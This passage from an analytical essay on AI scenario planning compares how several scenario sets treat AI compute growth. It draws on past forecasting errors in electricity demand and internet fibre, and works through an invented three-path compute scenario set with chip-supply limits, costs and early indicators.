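That is almost exactly the published forecast of 373 GW. Europe 2031 describes growth as having already slowed from 3.4 times a year to 2.2, but doesn't state what the 3.4 measures. The 3.4 is close to Epoch AI's estimates for growth in computing power. If it does measure computing power, and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, it corresponds to about 2.4 times a year in gigawatts, and most of the apparent slowdown so far comes from the change of unit.

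With the units settled, it is possible to check what would happen if growth did not slow at all:

30 GW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 1,550 GW

About 1,520 GW of this would be new, nearly twice what the EUV machines could produce even if they made only AI chips. So if the estimate of the number of machines is right, capacity cannot keep growing 2.2-fold a year until 2031. The highest constant growth rate they could support is just under 2-fold a year if all of them made AI chips, and about 1.7-fold if half did. The forecast of 373 GW would need only about two-fifths of the machines' theoretical output.

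This leaves it physically possible for the compute stock to keep growing at its recent rate, which Epoch AI puts at 2.6 times a year in H100-equivalents. More efficient chips would supply part of that growth, so the stock measured in gigawatts would grow about 1.86 times a year. It would reach roughly 660 GW by 2031 and take about three-quarters of everything the EUV machines could make. Makers of phones and ordinary computers would have to give up most of their advanced chips.

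Converted the same way, the slowing forecast still implies that computing power will grow about 22-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That is less than half the 46-fold increase at the recent rate, but more than the 11- to 16-fold increase implied by SemiAnalysis' reduced spending forecast. The slowing forecast is also closer to *AI 2027* than the two headline figures imply. If capacity kept growing at a little under 1.25 times a year after 2031, it would pass 435 GW in 2032, about two years later than *AI 2027* projected.

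Europe 2031 describes two futures with the same total amount of AI compute worldwide. In the default scenario, Europe has slightly over 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, or almost 21 GW. In the epilogue, European governments adopt a much more ambitious policy and aim for 15%, or about 56 GW. Most of the difference comes out of the American share. Europe 2031 therefore treats the location of compute as the critical uncertainty and the total amount as a baseline assumption.

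The reason given is that the supply chain already makes AI chips about as fast as it can, so a chip installed in France is one that somebody else does not get. This argument holds as long as supply is the limit. SemiAnalysis' November 2026 forecast suggests that by 2028 or 2029 the limit could be money. A large European programme could then pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have ordered, and the world total would rise. Even a small rise could matter, since the extra 35 GW that Europe wants is almost a tenth of the forecast total.

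Measuring compute in gigawatts also affects the regional shares. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 says it chose gigawatts because policymakers have to plan electricity grids, and because Europe and the United States use the same chips. Gigawatts work well for comparing those two regions, but a scenario about rivalry between the United States and China would need H100-equivalents.

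### The sets compared

Europe 2031 uses a single numerical path for compute growth, while the Centre for Future Generations uses different figures across its scenarios. The British and OECD sets describe faster and slower compute growth in words and combine it with other causes of fast or slow progress. None of the sets below assigns a probability to any compute path, so a planner cannot use them to judge how likely a slowdown is.

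| Scenario set | Is compute named as a factor? | Does it vary between scenarios? | What makes it vary? | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Only as part of "constraints" on access | Not scored separately | Not separated from ownership and access | None |
| GO-Science, June 2026 | Yes, as one of eight parts of capability | Yes, without growth rates | Technical limits, conflict, or demand that outruns supply | None, out of scope |
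| Health department's adaptation | Within capability, which it fixed as high | Only as limits on using AI | Demand, energy prices and planning rules | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Yes, as an uncertain input | Yes, though the slow scenarios leave it open | Investors' returns, energy and infrastructure | None, but experts expected the middle two |
| Centre for Future Generations | Chip supply considered, then left out of the nine core factors | Yes, starting at 2.5 to 3.5 times a year | The events of each story | Considered and rejected |
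| Europe 2031 | Yes, in its own forecast | No, only the regional shares do | European policy, which moves compute between regions | None |

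## What each choice costs, and how to combine them

If a planner assumes compute growth in every scenario and growth then stalls, every plan tested against those scenarios may fail at once. If the planner varies compute growth across scenarios and it continues, the planner could have explored another uncertainty instead, and people may have delayed decisions while they waited for a slowdown. The consultancy Bain (2025) warned technology executives that a company that builds for continued growth could be left with ruinous idle capacity if growth slows, while one that bets on a slowdown could have too little capacity to serve its customers if growth continues.

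### When every scenario shares an assumption

Suppose an electricity company has four scenarios for 2030. They differ on employment, regulation and which country leads in AI, but data centres in the company's area use three times as much power in all four. The company tests a plan for a new gas-fired power station and finds that it makes money in every scenario. The power station depends on that growth in demand, and the company hasn't tested what happens without it, but managers could easily take the result as strong support for the plan. Adding ten more scenarios with the same assumption would make the support look stronger without testing the assumption.

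American electricity companies made a mistake of this kind after 1973. Forecasters had expected demand to grow by 5% to 7% a year or more, according to NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. From 1974 the industry's reliability council, NERC, published a new projection every year. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, found that these projections had been too high and that NERC had lowered the growth rate each year. NREL charts the utilities' own figures, and the last column here follows from them:

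| Year of projection | Growth expected per year | Extra demand expected after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1986 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1992 | 2.0% | 22% |

For years, the forecasters adjusted too little to the evidence. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the projections from 1974 to 1983, suggests that they had not expected the economy to slow, and that they had either assumed high electricity prices would pass or underestimated how much customers would cut back. NREL adds that conservation measures from the 1970s continued through the 1980s, along with new efficiency standards for appliances. Any of these could have been the basis for a low-demand scenario in 1974.

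Extending a trend makes it easy to miss such causes. In 1972, the US Department of the Interior forecast total energy use in 2000 by extending the 3.6% annual growth of the previous two decades. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, reports that the forecast was 201 exajoules and actual use was 105. Calculating back from the forecast, actual growth was about 1.2% a year. Gadgil, a Berkeley Lab scientist, criticises trend projection for discouraging people from looking for the forces behind a trend.

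Electricity is an imperfect guide to AI compute, which has been growing far faster and for a much shorter time. But the slow correction should worry anyone whose scenarios end in 2030, because the utilities took about eight years to bring their growth rate down from 5.7% to 2.2% and an AI planner has only four years.

### Growth that continued after the money stopped

Internet traffic is a harder case, because it kept growing even though the telecommunications industry crashed in 2000. American backbone traffic (the data carried on the main long-distance links) was roughly doubling every year. Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, estimates it at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month in December 2000 and 40,000 to 70,000 a year later.

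The industry had built for much faster growth. A popular claim held that traffic doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold a year instead of twofold. Two people were often cited for a similar claim of doubling every 100 days. In a 2010 email to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko explained that they had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only at one company, UUNet. People had applied the growth rate of one quantity to another. A planner might make the same mistake by applying the growth rate of the largest training run to the world's compute stock.

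Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, gives the result. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies laid five times as many miles of long-distance fibre, and technical advances let each fibre carry 100 times as much data:

5 × 100 = 500 times the capacity

Traffic grew about 16-fold over the same four years, so capacity outgrew it by a factor of about 30. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) dates the crash to when investors realised how far capacity, finished and under construction, exceeded demand. Odlyzko's later paper, *Internet Traffic Growth*, reports that traffic was still growing at close to its old rate after the crash.

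A planner in 1998 could therefore have been right to assume in every scenario that traffic would double every year, but wrong to assume in every scenario that the companies carrying it would stay healthy. For AI, the equivalent is to separate how much people use AI from how much new capacity investors will fund, since use could keep rising for years after investors stop funding new data centres.

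A scenario labelled only "low compute growth" could mean either a financing crash or a chip shortage, which would have very different effects. Odlyzko thought the surplus of long-distance fibre was so large that people should regard it as free. If a crash left a similar surplus of AI chips, a hospital or a small developer might find computing cheaper than ever, while the firms that had built the data centres went bankrupt. In a shortage caused by war, the same hospital would pay more and get less.

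The comparison has limits. Fibre stays useful for decades, but AI chips age within a few years, so a lasting halt to purchases would eventually shrink the compute stock. Much of the fibre was also idle, whereas in November 2026 the companies renting out AI chips had almost none to spare.

### Waiting for a slowdown that does not come

Suppose a government is deciding whether to hire and train inspectors for advanced AI systems, and two of its four scenarios have compute growth slowing in 2028. Officials might reasonably wait until then to decide, because they will know more. If growth continues, they will start two years late and still have to train everyone.

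Waiting can be the right choice. Chermack and colleagues describe research by Smit and Moraitis that combines scenarios with methods for putting a price on flexibility. One case is an airport that expands in stages because future passenger numbers are uncertain, and it can add a terminal later. Waiting is a poor choice when rivals move first or when the missing capacity would take longer to build than the time the planner will have. A slowdown scenario can make people forget to check for these two conditions.

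*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts and is the best evidence that people tend to expect too little from AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, allowing six to 18 months would have worked well.

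Some of the misses were large:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software tasks at 80% reliability, most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
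| AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium problems, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026 |

Todd attributes the error to forecasting the middle of two possible trends. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the older trend. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, and the faster pace continued. A planner with a fast scenario and a slow one can easily make the same mistake by preparing for the average.

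Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. Respondents expected FrontierMath scores of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they missed by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own fast-progress scenario, AI 2027, and found that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as expected. They later raised this to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. Even so, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

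None of these exercises scores forecasts of the compute stock. AI capability has lately grown faster than compute, so people could have underestimated capability without underestimating compute. Todd also published in October, three weeks before SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of chip spending, and the one forecast that Todd suspects was too high was for the leading developers' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026. The scoring is therefore a good reason not to plan on weak AI, but much weaker evidence that investors will keep buying chips at the recent rate.

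### Whether a slowdown earns its place

A planner can compare the two errors with some simple arithmetic. A slowdown scenario is worth adding if:

probability of the slowdown × loss from being unprepared > cost of the place it takes

In an invented example, a planner gives a slowdown before 2030 a probability of 0.2. Being unprepared for it would cost £50 million, and including it in the scenario set costs £5 million. The expected loss from leaving it out is 0.2 × £50 million = £10 million, which is more than £5 million, so the planner includes it.

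Most of the drawback of including a scenario is that the planner has to leave out another. If the one left out is a scenario in which an AI supplier cuts off its foreign customers, with a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 100, the expected loss from omitting it is 0.05 × 100 = 5. A planner with several candidates would score them all this way and keep those with the highest scores. Without this comparison, almost any disaster would be included, because a large enough loss outweighs a very small probability.

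The loss should also include only what the scenario would help to prevent, so a slowdown scenario is most useful to people who can still change their plans. If managers have already signed contracts that fix most of their costs, reading about the slowdown might save them only 20 of the 50. Then 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the scenario is no longer worth including.

The difficulty is that many scenario writers refuse to give probabilities. GO-Science argues that scenarios are for situations in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities does not remove this uncertainty. A second, practical reason is that a reader who sees "60%" beside one scenario may ignore the rest.

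The calculation doesn't require an exact probability. In the example, the slowdown is worth including if its probability is above 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1, so the planner only has to judge whether it is more or less likely than one in ten. A planner unwilling to make even that judgment can compare the losses alone and ask which mistake they would regret more, much as Shell's planners did with their phantom scenarios.

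The planner has to define "slowdown" before estimating how likely one is or how much damage it would do. Given the November revisions, the chance that the compute stock grows more slowly than 2.6-fold a year is probably well above one in ten. A complete halt is much less likely but would do more damage.

### Designs between the two

Planners can also combine the two approaches by fixing compute growth for the next year or two, while existing orders largely determine it, and varying it between scenarios after that. Errors in long forecasts tend to accumulate in the later years. In the 1950s, the United Nations expected world electricity demand to rise from about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 1952 to 5,000 in 1975 and 19,000 in 2000. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that this forecast was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000. The UN had expected demand to grow by about 5.5% a year after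 1975, but growth was closer to 3.5%.

With this design, the planner has to choose the date of the branch, and that date may be wrong. The oil crisis came two years earlier than in Shell's scenarios. If a war stopped chip production in 2027, a set that branches in 2028 would have no scenario for it.

Another option is to fix a minimum amount of compute and let growth beyond it vary. The health department did something similar when it kept only scenarios with fairly capable AI. For compute, the minimum could be what companies have already installed or ordered. This lets every scenario include growth without committing to a rate. But a minimum low enough to hold in nearly any future may be too low to help with a decision. A grid operator, for example, learns little from being told that demand will not fall. Readers may also treat the minimum as the forecast.

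A planner who wants a single compute path can keep it and test the finished plan with a shock. One of GO-Science's categories of shocks is "Things we expect to continue, but what if they do not?" Its example is big technology companies failing to stay at the forefront of AI, but a halt in compute growth fits equally well. The planner asks whether the shock makes some scenarios more likely, how it changes conditions in the sector, and what preparations would help.

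This takes less work than a whole scenario, and managers who won't accept a scenario may accept it. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, leaders rejected the scenarios that challenged their assumptions, yet Chermack and colleagues report that the discussions still led to partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist. But planners usually imagine a shock in an otherwise unchanged world, and a real fall in chip purchases would also change share prices, wages and the balance between rival suppliers. GO-Science presents shocks as unlikely events with a high impact, whereas slower growth in compute is quite likely. Planners who treat it as a shock may discuss it only briefly at the end of a workshop.

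Compute can also vary within the scenarios without being an axis. In GO-Science's set, conflict limits it in one scenario and overwhelming demand makes it scarce in others. This gives each shortage a cause, but so much else changes between scenarios that a planner can't tell what made a plan fail. If a hospital's plan works in Augmented Growth and fails in Open Frontier, the reason could be scarce compute, weaker AI or more cyberattacks. GO-Science also warns that compute, data, energy and infrastructure could be significant constraints in many futures, so compute may be scarce in more futures than these scenarios show.

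Finally, planners can name indicators that would make them revise their scenarios. GO-Science tells users to ask how they would know that they were moving towards one of the futures, and what they would have to measure. This takes little effort and can be combined with any of the other designs. It fails if nobody is responsible for watching the indicators, or if the signal comes too late to act on. Regular revision isn't enough either, since the utilities revised their forecasts every year and kept expecting too much. It helps to write down in advance what reading would change the plan, and how.

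### A set worked through

The following invented set of scenarios treats the near years as fixed, branches in 2028 and uses indicators. It measures capacity in gigawatts, the unit a grid operator needs. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Epoch AI assumes that every chip runs at full power and multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. Actual use was lower.

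In every scenario, capacity doubles in 2026 and again in 2027:

30 GW × 2 × 2 = 120 GW at the start of 2028

From there it grows by a different factor in each scenario:

120 × 1.1³ ≈ 160 GW

120 × 1.5³ = 405 GW

120 × 2³ = 960 GW

Doubling power use in a year would be close to the recent trend. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, so twice the power would mean about 2.8 times the computing. The compute stock has recently grown 2.6 times a year.

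The 120 GW figure is a baseline assumption, not a predetermined element. If companies spend as much on chips in 2027 as in 2026, and a gigawatt costs the same, they will add another 30 GW and reach 90 GW. If spending grows by 60%, as SemiAnalysis forecast in November, they will reach about 108 GW. A planner who wants a figure that existing orders support should use 90 GW and describe the other 30 GW as an assumption.

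The three paths look quite different when the totals are broken down by year. The computing column assumes that each year's new chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt as the previous year's and that owners retire no chips. The costs use two estimates: about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and about $50 billion, which the chip researcher Dylan Patel gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026.

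| Yearly growth from 2028 | Added in 2028 | Added in 2030 | Total at the start of 2031 | Computing power compared with 2028 | Cost of the 2030 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 12 GW | 15 GW | 160 GW | 1.9 times | $0.4 to $0.7 trillion |
| 1.5 times | 60 GW | 135 GW | 405 GW | 7.5 times | $4 to $7 trillion |
| 2 times | 120 GW | 480 GW | 960 GW | 21 times | $14 to $24 trillion |

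On this path, growth slows to 1.1 times a year, and companies add only 12 GW in 2028, down from 60 GW in 2027. Demand for new chips therefore falls by four-fifths. The scenario needs a cause large enough to explain that drop, such as a war over Taiwan or a general loss of confidence among lenders. Permit freezes in a few American states would not be enough. Computing power still nearly doubles by 2031, because the few new chips are much better than the old ones.

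On the middle path, additions stay at their 2027 level in 2028 and then grow by half each year, which would take $4 trillion of capital spending in 2030. In 2025, Bain estimated that capital spending of $500 billion a year would require $2 trillion in annual revenue, and that revenue would still fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI. At that four-to-one ratio, $4 trillion would require $16 trillion in annual revenue, about a seventh of world output. AI revenue has since grown faster than most people expected, but reaching $16 trillion by 2030 would require a transformation of the economy.

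If companies instead kept adding 60 GW a year, capacity would reach 300 GW in 2031. SemiAnalysis' revised spending forecast gives nearly the same total if the cost per gigawatt stays the same. A planner could sensibly lower the middle path to 300 GW and keep 405 GW for a scenario in which AI has started to speed up economic growth.

### Checking the top figure

The top path also needs more chips than the world could make, if Dylan Patel's estimate is right. The limit comes from EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into chips, and each has to go through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and the memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

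2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4 machines for each gigawatt a year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. The world had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026 and should have about 700 by the end of 2030. If they all made AI chips, they could supply:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

The top path needs 480 GW in 2030 alone, or 2.4 times as much. By Patel's yearly delivery figures, the machines could supply at most about 520 GW from 2028 to 2030, and capacity would reach 640 GW in 2031. That growth of about 1.75 times a year would leave no advanced chips for phones or ordinary computers.

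ASML's expansion plans have grown since Patel spoke. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML now expects even this to fall short of demand in both years and is looking for ways to add more. If both increases applied fully to EUV machines and deliveries then stayed level, the ceiling for 2031 would rise from 640 to about 700 GW. New machines add to supply only gradually, and a chip factory takes two to three years to build, so decisions made after 2027 will have little effect on the total.

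The planner should therefore cut the top path to 640 GW or less, or keep 960 GW as an extreme test and state what it would require, such as chipmakers finding a way to get far more computing capacity out of each machine.

### What to watch

Each path would leave signs before 2028:

| Path | Early signs |
|---|---|
| 160 GW | Rents for existing chips fall, tenants cancel leases, and few large sites start construction in 2027 |
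| 300 to 405 GW | Companies start about as much new capacity in 2027 as they did for the year before, and chips stay in use as new sites open |
| 640 GW or more | Chip factories start construction well beyond present plans, ASML's customers place firm orders for 2029 and 2030, and phone makers lose access to advanced chips |

Construction is probably the best single indicator, because large sites take a year or more to build. At the end of 2027, the planner could count the capacity due to open in 2028. The original paths add 12, 60 and 120 GW that year, so the halfway points are 36 and 90 GW. A count below 36 GW would favour the slow path, and a count above 90 GW would favour the fast one.

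By September 2026, Epoch AI's data centre database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the coverage stayed the same, the thresholds in that database would be about 16 and 40 GW. But the coverage is expanding, so some of the apparent growth will come from sites newly added to the database. The planner should compare the same sites from year to year.

Signs from suppliers need more caution. Xinhua reports that some of ASML's customers were interested in ordering machines for 2029 and even 2030, which seems to point to the fastest path. But interest is weaker evidence than an order, and ASML made its statement a month before SemiAnalysis cut its forecast. Chipmakers buy machines for the demand they expect, just as the telecommunications companies laid fibre for traffic that never arrived. In 2000, a planner who watched only the miles of fibre would have seen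 rapid growth right up to the crash. Rents and the share of chips in use are better evidence of whether anyone needs the capacity, so a planner should want them to agree with the signs from suppliers before moving to the fast path.
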